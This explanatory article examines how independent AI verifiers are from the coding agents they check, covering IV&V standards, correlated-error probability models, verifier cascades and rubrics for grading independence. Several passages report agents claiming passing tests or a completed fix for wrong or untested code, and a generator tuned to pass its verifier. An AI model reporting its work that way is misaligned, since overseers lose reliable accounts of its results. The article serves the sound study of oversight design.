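# Structural independence of AI verifiers from the systems they check

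## What an independent verifier is, and four proposed ways to get one

Developers now use AI systems to check the work of other AI systems. One agent (a language model that can run commands, edit files and use other tools) writes a program or a report, and a second agent inspects it before anyone relies on it. This check adds little if the second agent misses the same errors that the first one makes, so designers try to make the checker independent of the system it checks. But "independent" can mean several things, and a checker can be independent in one sense without being independent in the others.

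Suppose the specification for a payment service, the written statement of what the software must do, forbids charging a customer twice for a retried payment. Each payment request carries an idempotency key, a label the server uses to recognise repeats, and the specification ties that key to the user. A coding agent misreads the rule as tying the key to the login session. It writes a server that stores keys per session, and a test that sends one payment twice within a session and checks that the customer is charged only once. The test passes, and the agent reports that all tests pass. But a customer who loses their connection, logs in again and retries the payment is charged twice, because the server doesn't recognise the key in the new session.

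In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) wrote this rule into one of their test services. The misreading is hypothetical; the agent in their experiment implemented the rule correctly but never tested it. In their general account, an agent forms an interpretation Ŝ of the specification S and derives both the program and the tests from Ŝ. If Ŝ differs from S, the program can pass the tests even though neither matches S.

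Current agents often write wrong programs that pass their own tests. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 73 tasks in which a software feature grows over several stages, and scored each stage with tests that the agents never saw. Agents ended 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so a pass on the agent's own tests gave almost no information about whether the program would pass the hidden ones. In 239 stages, the agent had inherited no failure from the stage before and had tested every acceptance criterion, but its tests still passed a wrong program. Wrong logic or a misread specification explained 54.4% of these. That category includes slips as well as misreadings, so the figure is only an upper bound on the share of cases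 like the payment server. In 34 of a sample of 60 such stages, the specification explicitly stated the missed expectation.

The generator is the agent that produces the work. An agentic verifier is an AI system that judges the generator's output and can use tools, gather evidence and run checks before it gives a verdict. The verifier in *VeriHarness* (2026), for instance, can trace a claim to its source, recompute a quantity and execute code. It runs on the same model as the generator but in separate contexts.

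A verifier can err by passing a wrong output, as the tests did with the payment server (a false acceptance), or by failing a correct one (a false rejection). *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a false rejection from OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues that many developers used to score coding agents. In one issue, the task was to show Python type hints in UML diagrams. The tests imported a helper function, `get_annotation`, that does not appear in the issue, so a program that draws the diagrams correctly can still fail.

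### Three meanings of independence

Independence can be organisational, informational or statistical. Organisational independence depends on who controls and pays the checker, and informational independence depends on what the checker has seen. A checker is statistically independent if it does not tend to err on the same cases as the generator.

Engineers worked out the organisational and informational senses of independence long before language models, in a practice called independent verification and validation (IV&V). NASA's *IV&V Overview* sums up verification as "Are we building the product right?" and validation as "Are we building the right product?" The main standard is IEEE Std 1012, from the engineers' professional body IEEE. Its first edition dates from 1986 and the current one from August 2025 (IEEE, 2025).

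In an annex to the 2004 edition, IEEE (2005) defined the independence of a checking team by three parameters. Technical independence requires people who did not develop the software, who form their own understanding of the problem and who use their own test tools. If they must share a tool with the developers, they test it first, in case a fault in the tool hides a fault in the software. Managerial independence requires a separate organisation that chooses what to examine, how and when, and reports its findings without needing the developers' permission. Financial independence places the budget outside the developers' control, so that nobody can hinder the check by cutting its funding. Regulations and standards generally require all three for software whose failure could cost lives or a mission. Under *SWE-141*, NASA requires independent checking for its top category of projects and for some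 in the next category.

US Air Force representatives told the National Academies committee behind *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a 1993 chapter on Space Shuttle software, that independent teams had found errors everyone else would have overlooked. But they also reported that the farther a team was from daily development, the later its findings arrived.

Managerial and financial independence are organisational, and technical independence is mostly informational. Sion and April apply all three to agents. Technical independence becomes context separation, which means that the verifier does not see the generator's conversation, reasoning or tests. The verifier may also run on a different model. Managerial independence means that the generator's control loop cannot start, configure or stop the verifier. Financial independence becomes a matter of incentives instead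 of a separate budget, because a verifier whose reward depends on a passing result has the same motive as the generator.

Let G be the event that the generator errs on a case, and V the event that the verifier errs on it. The two events are statistically independent when P(G and V) = P(G) × P(V). If each system errs on 10% of cases, both would err on 1% of cases if their errors were independent, and on 10% if their errors overlapped completely. Engineers call joint errors common-cause failures when they come from something the two systems share.

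Organisational and informational independence are arrangements that an inspector can confirm from a contract, a budget or an access log before the verifier has judged anything. Statistical independence is an outcome, and measuring it takes many cases with known answers. IEEE nevertheless justified the arrangements by their expected effect on the outcome. It warned in an annex that checkers inside the developer's own organisation may miss an error because they share the assumptions, or the working environment, that hid it from their colleagues. In a table on reused software elsewhere in the 2004 edition, IEEE treats similar errors from two independent sources as improbable, although Knight and Leveson's experiment had already found that separately developed programs fail in correlated ways. Whether an arrangement can establish statistical independence was therefore an open problem for human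 teams, and it is the central problem for AI verifiers. Schemes that grade independence by what two systems share do not solve it, because they also describe the arrangement and do not measure whether the systems' errors are correlated.

### Why independence is not accuracy

A coin toss is independent of every generator. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and a coin toss determines whether each one passes. The tosses will pass about 50 of the wrong outputs and reject about 450 of the right ones. About one in ten of the outputs that pass will still be wrong.

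Another verifier might catch 98 of the 100 wrong outputs and reject none of the right ones. The two it misses may both come from a misreading it shares with the generator. Only 2 of the 902 outputs it passes are wrong, so it is far more useful than the coin. But running it again will not help much, because it will probably pass the same two. They are in its blind spot, a class of the generator's errors that it almost never catches. A weaker verifier that reads such cases differently could catch them.

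A raw excess of joint errors is poor evidence that a verifier and a generator share a cause of error. This verifier errs on 0.2% of cases, so independence predicts 0.2 joint errors in 1,000, and there are 2. But a verifier that never rejects correct outputs can err only where the generator has already erred, whether or not the two share a cause of error.

Sion and April planted 46 faults in three small services. A verifier that ran on the generator's own model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, but in a fresh context, detected them in 95.4% of trials. A verifier that ran on GPT-5.5, from another provider, detected them in 85.1%, although it was more independent by arrangement. Because the experiment used only one pair of models, it cannot separate the effect of a different provider from a difference in ability.

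Tests can also be useful when they have no independence. In *TDD-Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a single agent write tests first, then revise both tests and code until it was satisfied. With GPT-5-mini, it completed 78.2% of the functions in a benchmark of real code repositories, compared with 61.3% for a standard coding agent. Writing the tests helped the agent build the code, but that doesn't establish whether passing them should persuade anyone else that the code works.

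### Four proposed properties

Four common proposals for making a verifier independent are to use a different model, use evidence from outside the generator, run checks as code, and use formal proof. Each removes some causes of error that a verifier and a generator can share.

A verifier on a different model does not share the generator's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what a model does. If it also comes from a different model family (the models of one developer or one base model), it shares less of the generator's training. Two copies of one model share training data and inductive biases, the leanings that favour one reading of an ambiguous text over another, so Sion and April expect the copies to make some of the same errors even in separate contexts. Changing the model does not remove what both developers' models learned from similar data, or what the verifier picks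 up from the generator. A different model that reads the generator's tests before forming its own view can adopt any misreading behind them. Sengupta, Briggs and Myshakivskyi (2026), whose company builds software with separate coding and testing agents, write of this separation in *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production* that "This is not formal independence." They point out that model providers offer no proof that two agents lack correlated biases.

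External grounding means basing the verdict on evidence that the generator did not write and cannot alter. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists database fields, checksums and transaction receipts among the sources that do not depend on a model's own account of what it did. In the payment case, the card processor's ledger would list two charges whatever the generator reported. Grounding removes the generator's report from the check, but the evidence still has to be chosen and interpreted. A web page can look right while the agent has changed the wrong account, and a sensor can give a plausible number after a calibration fault. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) tested how models interpret execution records. In one condition, a Qwen3 model reported the facts correctly in 40 of 50 responses but reached the right verdict in only 32. In software,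 it is also hard to keep the generator from altering the evidence, because a coding agent often tests a repository by running the code it has just edited. In one of Gao's cases, an agent's edit broke a function that the test runner also needed. Neither requested test suite ran, but the agent claimed a fix.

With an executable check, a program produces the verdict, so no model's opinion enters at the moment of judgment. But as Afoud and Wu (2026) write in *VReAct*, "determinism buys repeatability, not correctness." A check passes any error its author did not write it to catch. Gao documents an example in the web framework Django, where calling `flush()` on an output wrapper did not flush the underlying stream. An agent asked to fix this put a flush inside `write()` instead. Django's official test writes some text, calls `flush()`, writes again, and then checks whether the stream was flushed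 at any point. The writes had flushed it, so the test passed even though `flush()` itself still did nothing. Shared training cannot explain this false acceptance, because the agent did not write the test. Agents that choose their own checks can also leave gaps in coverage. In 75.3% of the failed runs that *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) examines, the agent had skipped a relevant check of what the user would actually do, or had tested a helper or stand-in component.

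Formal constraints go further than tests, which only sample a program's behaviour. The developer states a property in a logical language, and a verifying program accepts the code only with a proof that the property holds for every input the statement covers. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small kernel checks the proof, so there is no need to trust whoever wrote it. The result still depends on the verifying program's assumptions and on which property was stated, and it does not show how the code and the statement came to match. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) describes an experiment with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, in which one agent wrote the formal specification and another the code, each meant to work from the source text alone. An audit found an implementation that would have passed the Dafny check even though it depended on the other agent's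 work in a way the protocol forbade.

### Specification error

In the payment case, the specification was right and the agent misread it, so a verifier that read the specification independently could catch the mistake. When the specification omits or misstates what the user wants, a correct reading leads to the wrong software. This is called specification error, and a verifier with all four properties can still miss it.

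Sengupta and colleagues had one agent build a payment system from a written contract and another write tests from the same contract without seeing the code. The system passed its tests after two cycles, but in production its final invoices did not deduct deposits that customers had paid outside the payment processor, and discounts were not applied to the amount charged. The contract did not cover either case. A tester on a different model would have worked from the same contract, more tests of the contract would have passed, and a proof would have shown only that the code met the contract. Outside evidence could have exposed the errors only if it showed what customers owed, and somebody would have had to know to look for it.

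Sion and April use a distinction from Zave and Jackson to locate the problem. Let R be what the stakeholders require, S the specification, W the assumptions about the environment, and P the program. Correct development needs both P ⊨ S (the program satisfies the specification) and S ∧ W ⊨ R (the specification and the assumptions together guarantee the requirement). Verification against S checks only the first relation, however independent the verifier is.

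The second relation fails often enough to matter. In *SpecFirst* (2026), one agent writes a specification by studying an existing compiled program, and another rebuilds the program from that specification. A manual review of 50 failures traced 10% to behaviour that the specification left out, 4% to wrong descriptions and 26% to descriptions so imprecise that the second agent had to guess. Another 52% arose in the implementation.

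Sion and April propose that, before any code is written, a person approve a list of what the software must demonstrate. Verifiers can help by pointing out gaps. Those that read the specification before the code produced at least one open question in 91.1% of runs. None of their questions addressed whether an administrator may read every user's documents, which was the example Sion and April gave of an open point.

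## Probability models of checkers that miss the same errors

A developer who doesn't fully trust one verifier can add a second, or run the same one again. If each misses 7% of wrong outputs and their misses are independent, the pair misses about 0.5%. But if some errors are hard for both to catch, the pair can miss several times that share, even if the verifiers have no contact. Reliability engineers explained why in the 1980s while studying programs that separate teams had written to one specification, and the same mathematics applies to chains of AI verifiers.

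### Independent given what?

High agreement between verifiers is not evidence of a shared weakness, because both verdicts depend on whether the output is right. Suppose two verifiers each accept 90% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones, and half of all outputs are right. Each verifier then accepts half of all outputs, so if their verdicts were unrelated, they would agree 50% of the time. They actually agree on 82% of outputs even if their errors are independent.

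To look for a shared weakness, one has to consider only wrong outputs and compare the share that both verifiers accept with the product of their separate miss rates. One can also test for independence on a single output. Suppose verifiers A and B examine one wrong program many times in separate sessions, and A accepts it in 30% of sessions and B in 40%. If neither influences the other, both will accept it in 12% of paired sessions. Keeping the verifiers apart secures this kind of independence, but it doesn't guarantee independence across different outputs. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) point out in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that two programs can be independent on every particular input and still tend to fail together on a randomly chosen one. If one program fails, the input was probably difficult, so the other is more likely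 to fail as well.

A program that always gives the same result on the same input can still have a failure probability because, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini explain in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), it is uncertain which input comes next. Language models add another source of uncertainty, because the same model can give different verdicts on the same output.

### Errors that are hard for everyone

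Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a population of programmers who could each write a program to the same specification. For each input, let t be the share of those programs that fail on it. If someone draws two programs at random, the chance that both fail on that input is t². Averaging over the inputs that users supply gives

P(both fail) = E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t)

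Here E is the average over inputs, and Var is the variance, which measures how widely t spreads around its average. If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be just (E[t])². The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only when t is the same on essentially every input. So programmers who never meet will write programs that fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought was unlikely in most applications.

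The formula also applies to checkers if t is the chance that a checker misses the error in a given wrong output. For example, if t is 0.02 for 90% of wrong outputs and 0.5 for the other 10%, the average is 0.068. Two checkers that missed errors independently would then both miss 0.068² = 0.0046 of the wrong outputs. Under the model, they both miss 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.0254, about 5.5 times as many. Nearly all of these joint misses are in the 10% with t = 0.5. If one checker misses an error, the chance that the other also misses it is 37%, compared with 6.8% under independence.

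The extra term depends on how much t varies, so a low failure rate doesn't imply independence. Eckhardt and Lee showed this with a hypothetical population of programs in which 98.98% of inputs cause no failures and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. The average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would bring the failure probability below one in a billion, but the variation in difficulty raises the number of programs needed to seventeen.

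This result is an average over pairs drawn at random, and a particular pair can do better. Two programs that fail on entirely different inputs never fail together, although independence predicts that they sometimes would. The theorem is a good reason to doubt that two given verifiers err independently, but a developer has to measure how far they depart from independence and in which direction.

### Checkers with different weaknesses

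Eckhardt and Lee drew all their programs from one population, so the same inputs were hard for everyone. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the programs come from different development methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. If t_A and t_B are the chances that A and B fail on an input, then

P(both fail) = E[t_A × t_B] = E[t_A] × E[t_B] + Cov(t_A, t_B)

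The covariance is positive when inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative when they tend to be easy for B. Because it can be negative, two programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose two checkers, A and B, each have the miss rates of the earlier example, but the 10% of wrong outputs that are hard for A don't overlap with the 10% that are hard for B. Joint misses fall to 0.0023, half the figure for independent checkers. If just 1% of wrong outputs are hard for both, the pair does exactly as well as an independent pair. If 5% are hard for both, joint misses rise to 0.0138, three times the independent figure.

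The formula also applies to a generator and its verifier. For each task, let g be the chance that the generator gets it wrong, and m the chance that the verifier passes the wrong output. The share of tasks that end in a false acceptance is then E[g] × E[m] + Cov(g, m). False acceptances are therefore rarer than the product of the averages if the verifier is weakest on tasks that the generator handles well, and more common if both do badly on the same tasks.

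Littlewood and colleagues applied the covariance model to different ways of finding faults in a single program, which is closer to the work of an AI verifier than running several programs and voting. Their data came from a laboratory study in which computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated railway-signalling programs. After exclusions, 27 students had read the code and 36 had tested the programs by running them. In the second program, one fault escaped 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers, while another escaped 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers. From these rates, they calculated that one reader and one tester together would miss 17.9% of the faults, compared with 21.7% if their misses were independent. In the first program, the covariance was slightly positive, and the pair would miss 19.9%, compared with 19.4% under independence.

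Each program had only eight planted faults, and the joint figures are calculated because no reader and tester actually worked as a pair. Still, in both programs the mixed pair would miss fewer faults than two readers or two testers. For the second program, two readers would miss 25.3% of the faults and two testers 32.9%. Littlewood and colleagues proved that if two methods would be equally good when each is applied twice, combining them always beats repeating either one, even if the covariance is positive. When one method is much weaker, applying the stronger one twice can work better. The two verifiers in Sion and April's experiment may not meet the condition of equal performance, because the one from the other provider caught fewer of the planted faults.

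Differences between types of fault explained much of the benefit. On average, 70% of readers and 29% of testers missed a fault in code that dealt with train subroutes, while 33% of readers and 55% of testers missed any other fault. Pooling both programs and using only these four averages, the researchers estimated that a mixed pair would miss 18.8% of faults, almost the same as the 18.9% calculated from the individual faults. But for two readers, the averages gave 20.7% instead of 24.4%, because they ignored differences between faults of the same type. So a developer who knows only a verifier's average miss rate for each type of error will probably overestimate how much running it twice helps.

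*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes individual programs more reliable but may also make them less diverse.

### How many votes a panel is worth

For more than two checkers, a common summary is the number of effective votes. Let r be the correlation between the misses of any two checkers, where 0 means that they miss errors independently and 1 means that they always miss the same ones. A panel of n checkers then has

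n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

effective votes. The formula comes from matching variances. The share of the panel that misses an error varies from case to case, and the formula gives the number of independent checkers whose share would vary as much. As n grows, it tends to 1/r. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives the example of a thousand-member committee with r = 0.1, which is worth about ten independent voters. At r = 0.5, as Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, note, no number of checkers delivers more than two opinions. They connect r to the beta factor, an older engineering measure of the share of failures that have a common cause.

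In Eckhardt and Lee's model, r equals Var(t) / (p(1 − p)), where p is the average of t. In the example with the hard 10%, r is 0.33, so a panel of such checkers, however large, is equivalent to at most about three independent votes.

For two checkers with different miss rates, a and b, the chance that both miss is ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)), where r is the correlation between their misses. Sion and April's two verifiers missed 4.6% and 14.9% of the planted faults. Both would miss 0.7% of the faults if their misses were independent, and 2.9% if r were 0.3.

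The number of effective votes measures how much the vote share fluctuates, which can be a poor guide to how often the majority is wrong. Aksu proves that a very large panel gets wrong only the cases on which its members are more likely to be wrong than right (leaving aside exact ties). If the miss rate on the hard 10% is 0.4 instead of 0.5, the panel has at most about four effective votes, but a large enough panel will still catch almost every error because most members vote correctly on the hard outputs. If the miss rate is 0.6, a large panel misses all the hard outputs, or 10% of the total, while a single checker misses only 7.8%. Eckhardt and Lee had already found that adding programs to a majority vote can make a system worse in this way.

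### Verifiers in series

Verifiers can also work in series, so that an answer passes only if every verifier accepts it. Aksu calls each verifier a gate. The odds that an answer is right are the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and an 80% chance means odds of 4. If a gate accepts a share β of right answers and a share α of wrong ones, passing it multiplies the odds by β/α. This result, the Odds Law, follows from Bayes' rule.

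In Aksu's example, a generator is right 55% of the time. Each gate accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so passing a gate multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 4. After one gate, 83.0% of the accepted answers are right, and after five gates, 99.92% are. A majority vote among the generator's own answers would need about 1,400 of them to reach 99.9%.

On a logarithmic scale, every gate adds the same amount, ln(β/α), so the chance of error shrinks exponentially as the chain grows. With enough gates, even a poor verifier can produce very reliable answers, as long as β exceeds α. But this holds only if the gates err independently, given whether the answer is correct. Aksu also proves that verifiers working from the same evidence cannot together do better than the best decision that evidence allows. If all they have is the generator's own test report, no number of them can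 recover what the report leaves out. Aksu did not fully solve the case of partly correlated errors, writing that "a tight theory of partially correlated verifier cascades remains open."

### Why later gates catch less

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, proposes a simple theory of this kind. In Han's model α varies from one wrong output to another, as t does in Eckhardt and Lee's. On any given wrong output, each gate accepts with that output's α, independently of the other gates. If the gates never reject a right answer, then

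log-odds after k gates = log-odds before − ln E[αᵏ]

When α is the same for every wrong output, this reduces to the Odds Law. When α varies, E[α²] is the probability that two checkers both miss a wrong output, as in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, and longer chains involve higher powers of α.

Each gate adds less than the one before because a larger share of the wrong outputs that reach it are hard to catch. With the miss rates of the earlier example, a gate accepts 2% of easy wrong outputs and 50% of hard ones. If 1,000 wrong outputs include 900 easy and 100 hard ones, the first gate lets through 68, of which 18 are easy and 50 hard. The second lets through about 25, nearly all of them hard, and the third about 13. The first gate therefore stops 93% of the wrong outputs that reach it, the second 63% and the third about half, although the gates are identical. If their errors were independent,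 each gate would stop 93%, and on average fewer than one of the 1,000 would get past all three.

Han's main example uses a smoother spread of difficulty, the Beta distribution. Nicola and Goyal (1990), in *Modeling of correlated failures and community error recovery in multiversion software*, had proposed a closely related model for programs that fail together. In Han's example, half of the generator's answers are right, a gate accepts 30% of the wrong ones on average, and the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer is 0.3. The second gate passes 51% of the wrong answers that the first accepted, and the fifth passes 74% of those that reach it. After five gates, 95.3% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 99.8% if the gates were independent, so the share that are wrong is about twenty times as high. After ten gates, 98.2% are right, and the share that are wrong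 is about 3,000 times what it would be with independent gates.

In this example the failure rate falls as a power of the number of gates k, roughly k^(−1.63), instead of exponentially. Doubling a long chain cuts failures by a factor of about three. If the gates missed errors independently, going from five gates to ten would cut failures by a factor of about 400. The exponent depends on how rare the nearly undetectable errors are, and the power law appears only if some errors have an α very close to 1. In the count of 1,000 outputs no α exceeds 0.5, so every later gate would stop about half of the errors that reach it.

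The slow decay also changes how many gates are worth using. If every gate costs the same, the best number of gates grows only with the logarithm of the value of a correct answer when their errors are independent. In Han's model, it grows as a power of that value until extra gates stop helping.

If a verifier has a complete blind spot, meaning errors that it accepts every time, adding more gates can improve accuracy only up to a limit. When the blind spot covers a share s of the generator's errors, the whole chain can multiply the odds that an accepted answer is right by at most 1/s. For example, if half the generator's answers are right and the blind spot covers 10% of its errors, at most 91% of accepted answers can be right.

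The correlation of 0.3 is between two verdicts on the same wrong answer, not between the generator and the verifier. If the generator and verifier share a weakness, the verifier accepts more of the generator's errors, which raises the average α and makes even the first gate less useful. The correlation between verdicts determines only how much the later gates add.

### When more gates do harm

Real verifiers also reject some right answers, and they are more likely to reject some than others, so Han lets β vary too. Another gate then helps only if it accepts the surviving right answers more often than the surviving wrong ones. In Han's second example, α has the same distribution as before, and a gate accepts two thirds of right answers on average. The table gives the share of accepted answers that are right, with and without false rejections.

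| Gates | No false rejections, independence | No false rejections, correlated | False rejections, independence | False rejections, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 83.2% | 75.1% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 91.7% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 98.2% | 78.7% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 99.97% | 75.1% |

When the model includes false rejections, reliability peaks at five gates and then declines, falling to 62.3% at twenty gates, which is lower than after a single gate. The fifth gate barely helps because it accepts 75.0% of the right answers that reach it and 74.2% of the wrong ones. A sixth would lower reliability because it would accept 76.5% of the right answers and 77.7% of the wrong ones. Five gates also reject about 82% of all the right answers.

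Under the Odds Law, gates help whenever β/α is above 1. In this example, the average ratio is 2.2, but that guarantees only that the first gate helps. If outputs that almost always pass are more common among the wrong answers than among the right ones, a long enough chain will accept mostly wrong answers.

Under the formula, false rejections lower the share of accepted answers that are right, contrary to Han's suggestion that they only add time when the generator keeps trying until an answer passes. With a single gate, 76.9% of accepted answers are right if the gate accepts every right answer, and 69.0% are right if it accepts only two thirds of them. New attempts with the same mix of right and wrong answers don't change either figure.

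### Measuring the correlation

To apply this theory, a developer has to know how α varies. Han shows that two verdicts per wrong output are enough to estimate the correlation. The developer collects wrong outputs from the generator on tasks with known answers, and runs the verifier twice on each. Let m₁ be the average acceptance rate, and m₂ the share of outputs that the verifier accepts both times. The correlation is then

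r = (m₂ − m₁²) / (m₁(1 − m₁))

If the verifier accepts 30% of wrong outputs on average and accepts 15.3% of wrong outputs both times, the correlation r is 0.3. If the two verdicts were independent, it would accept 9% both times. Han tried the method on 4,000 simulated outputs with a true correlation of 0.30. Two verdicts per output gave an estimate of 0.274, and three or more gave almost exactly 0.30.

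The ceiling is much harder to estimate. In one of Han's simulations, the verifier always accepts 10% of the errors, so the ceiling is 91%. In another, it accepts each of those errors with probability 0.97, so a long enough chain would catch everything. The two cases are hard to distinguish with five verdicts per output, because a verifier that accepts an error with probability 0.97 will accept it five times in a row 86% of the time. With fifty verdicts, that figure drops to 22%, and Han could distinguish them. The distinction makes little difference for a chain of only a few gates, since an error that passes each gate 97% of the time will usually pass them all.

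A verifier's miss rate has to be measured on the generator's own wrong outputs, because a verifier can catch nearly every error that a researcher plants and still miss the kind that its generator tends to make. Sion and April's detection rates, for example, are for planted faults, so they don't establish how often a verifier would miss the generator's own mistakes. An estimate can also go out of date. Aksu points out that a generator optimised to pass a verifier may come to produce the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. If wrong answers come to pass as often as right ones, the verifier doesn't raise the share of right answers among the outputs it accepts, whatever ratio the developer measured beforehand.

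Han's theory also assumes that the verdicts are exchangeable, meaning that every gate has the same chance of accepting a given output. This assumption fits repeated runs of one verifier at a setting that lets its answers vary, but not a chain of different models, where one model may nearly always reject an output that another nearly always accepts. Yet Han's main practical advice is to build such mixed chains, by changing the model family or the source of evidence instead of adding gates. Han acknowledges this mismatch and proposes giving each gate its own acceptance rate as the next step. Littlewood and Miller's covariance already allows for different acceptance rates in the case of two checkers, and a developer could estimate it by running both on the same wrong outputs.

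So far Han has tested the theory only on simulated data. In one test, Han fitted the model to eight verdicts per output and predicted 95.4% reliability at five gates, where the true value was 95.3%. But the data came from the kind of model Han was fitting, so the match shows that the estimation method works if the model is right, not that real verifiers behave this way. In July 2026, Han knew of no one who had measured this correlation on a real generator and verifier, but said such a measurement was in progress.

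## Grading independence by what two systems share

Three schemes from 2026 describe or grade a verifier's independence by which model it runs on, what it has read or who controls it, without measuring errors. Such a grade can replace a measurement only if systems that share fewer parts also miss fewer of the same errors.

### What each scheme counts

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, distinguishes four kinds of independence, each of which a verifier either has or lacks. A verifier has context independence if it can't see the conversation in which the generator produced the output, and temporal independence if it reviews the output once, with no memory of earlier rounds. It has structural independence if it does not work under the generator in a role that invites deference, and model independence if it is a different model, typically from another developer. Song also records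 information restriction, which means the verifier receives only the output, without the original request, and so has to judge the output on its own merits instead of checking it against stated requirements. But in the payment case, a verifier that never saw the specification could only guess that the idempotency key should belong to the user.

Yes-or-no answers are not always easy to get right. The first version of Song's paper wrongly listed one verifier as having seen the request and another as lacking context independence, although both ran in new sessions. Yes-or-no answers also don't show differences of degree. A small model and a top-tier one both count as independent of the generator, however much training data they share with it. Song warns that a different model may still have the same training data or correlated errors, and leaves that question to experiment.

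Sion and April, who adapted IEEE's three parameters to agents, also consider who controls the verifier and what it gains from passing a program. They assign no scores, but they set working rules. The generator's own tests never count as evidence by themselves. The verifier writes its first tests before it sees the program. The generator receives the inputs on which its program failed but never the tests, so it can't tune the program to the tests. The verifier does not repair the faults it finds, because repairing them would make it a second generator with a generator's incentives.

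Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three axes. The principal axis concerns who controls the auditor. The substrate axis concerns the technical parts that the verifier and the generator share: model family and version, fine-tuning data, tools, guardrails and hosting. The evidence axis concerns who could have altered the evidence without detection.

| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
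|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model family and version, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting | The agent's own report |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | A different model version, but shared tools, guardrails or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays | A different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud | Signed records in a log with an outside witness |
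| 3 | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared learned component, a separate data path, and full disclosure that others can verify | Records from hardware that proves which code ran |

The evidence grades rank records by the tampering they would reveal. The lowest is the agent's own report, which the agent can falsify. Next is a provider's log, which the agent can't falsify but the provider or the operator can still rewrite. At grade 2, the agent's tool calls are signed and an outside witness holds a fingerprint of the log, so any later change produces a mismatch. A dishonest provider could still invent a record before the witness sees it. Grade 3 closes this gap with hardware that issues a signed statement of which program it ran, although it still depends on trusting that hardware. Each grade exposes all the tampering that the grade below it does,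 and more, so the order holds whatever the systems' error rates are. The grades concern only tampering, and a genuine record of a program's run does not prove that the program behaved correctly.

The three schemes can lead to different conclusions about the same verifier. Suppose a verifier runs on another developer's model, checks the payment server in a fresh session, and relies on the generator's report that all tests passed. By Song's questions, it is independent in both context and model. By Sion and April's definition, it lacks full technical independence because it has received the generator's test results. Ghanem and Al-Bander's rubric gives its evidence a 0. But their rubric has no grade for context separation, so a verifier with the generator's model, prompts, tools and hosting gets a substrate grade of 0 whether or not it has read the generator's conversation.

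### The lowest grade counts

Ghanem and Al-Bander set an audit's overall grade to the lowest of its three grades. If a regulator appoints the auditor, the audit earns a principal grade of 3, but it still gets 0 overall if the auditor runs the generator's own model on the generator's own reports. They defend this rule by assuming that someone who wants an undeserved pass can attack whichever axis is weakest. A captured auditor will approve anything, a verifier with the generator's weaknesses will miss what the generator missed, and altered records can support any conclusion. An average of the three grades would overstate the assurance such an audit provides.

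The argument applies better to fraud than to honest error. In the payment case nobody tampers with anything, so a log the operator could have rewritten is as informative as a tamper-proof one. The rule also treats a 1 on one axis as equal to a 1 on another, and Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that they have not calibrated the axes against each other.

### How shared parts create a floor

The substrate grades rest on a common-shock model, a standard way for reliability engineers to represent common-cause failures. Take one kind of error. Each part that the generator and the verifier share has some chance (c₁ for the first part, c₂ for the second, and so on) of making both systems miss the error for the same reason. The generator misses an error by letting it into its output, and the verifier by passing it. If the parts act independently of each other, the chance that at least one of them causes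 a common miss is

c = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…(1 − cₙ)

When no shared part causes a miss, each system still misses the error with probability q, independently of the others. A single system's total miss rate is therefore

p = c + (1 − c)q

and the chance that k systems with the same shared parts all miss the error, counting the generator as one of them, is

P(all k miss) = c + (1 − c)qᵏ

The second term shrinks towards zero as k grows, but the first does not depend on k. The share of errors that escape therefore can't fall below c, however many verifiers a developer adds.

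Suppose a generator and its verifiers run on the same model, which makes them all miss 3% of possible errors. They also read records through the same connector, which cuts off long lists and makes them all miss 2%. The share of errors they all miss because of these shared parts, c, is then 1 − 0.97 × 0.98, or 4.94%. If each system also has a separate 5% chance, q, of missing any other error, one system misses 9.7% of the errors, two together miss 5.2% and three miss 4.95%. Adding more of these verifiers would gain almost nothing, because the combined miss rate can't fall below c. But a single verifier that erred independently of the generator and missed 10% of errors would leave only about 1% undetected. Giving the same-model verifiers a different connector from the generator's would lower c to 3%.

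The ratio c/p is the beta factor, the share of a system's misses that have a common cause. In this model, the correlation between two systems' misses is

r = c(1 − q)/p

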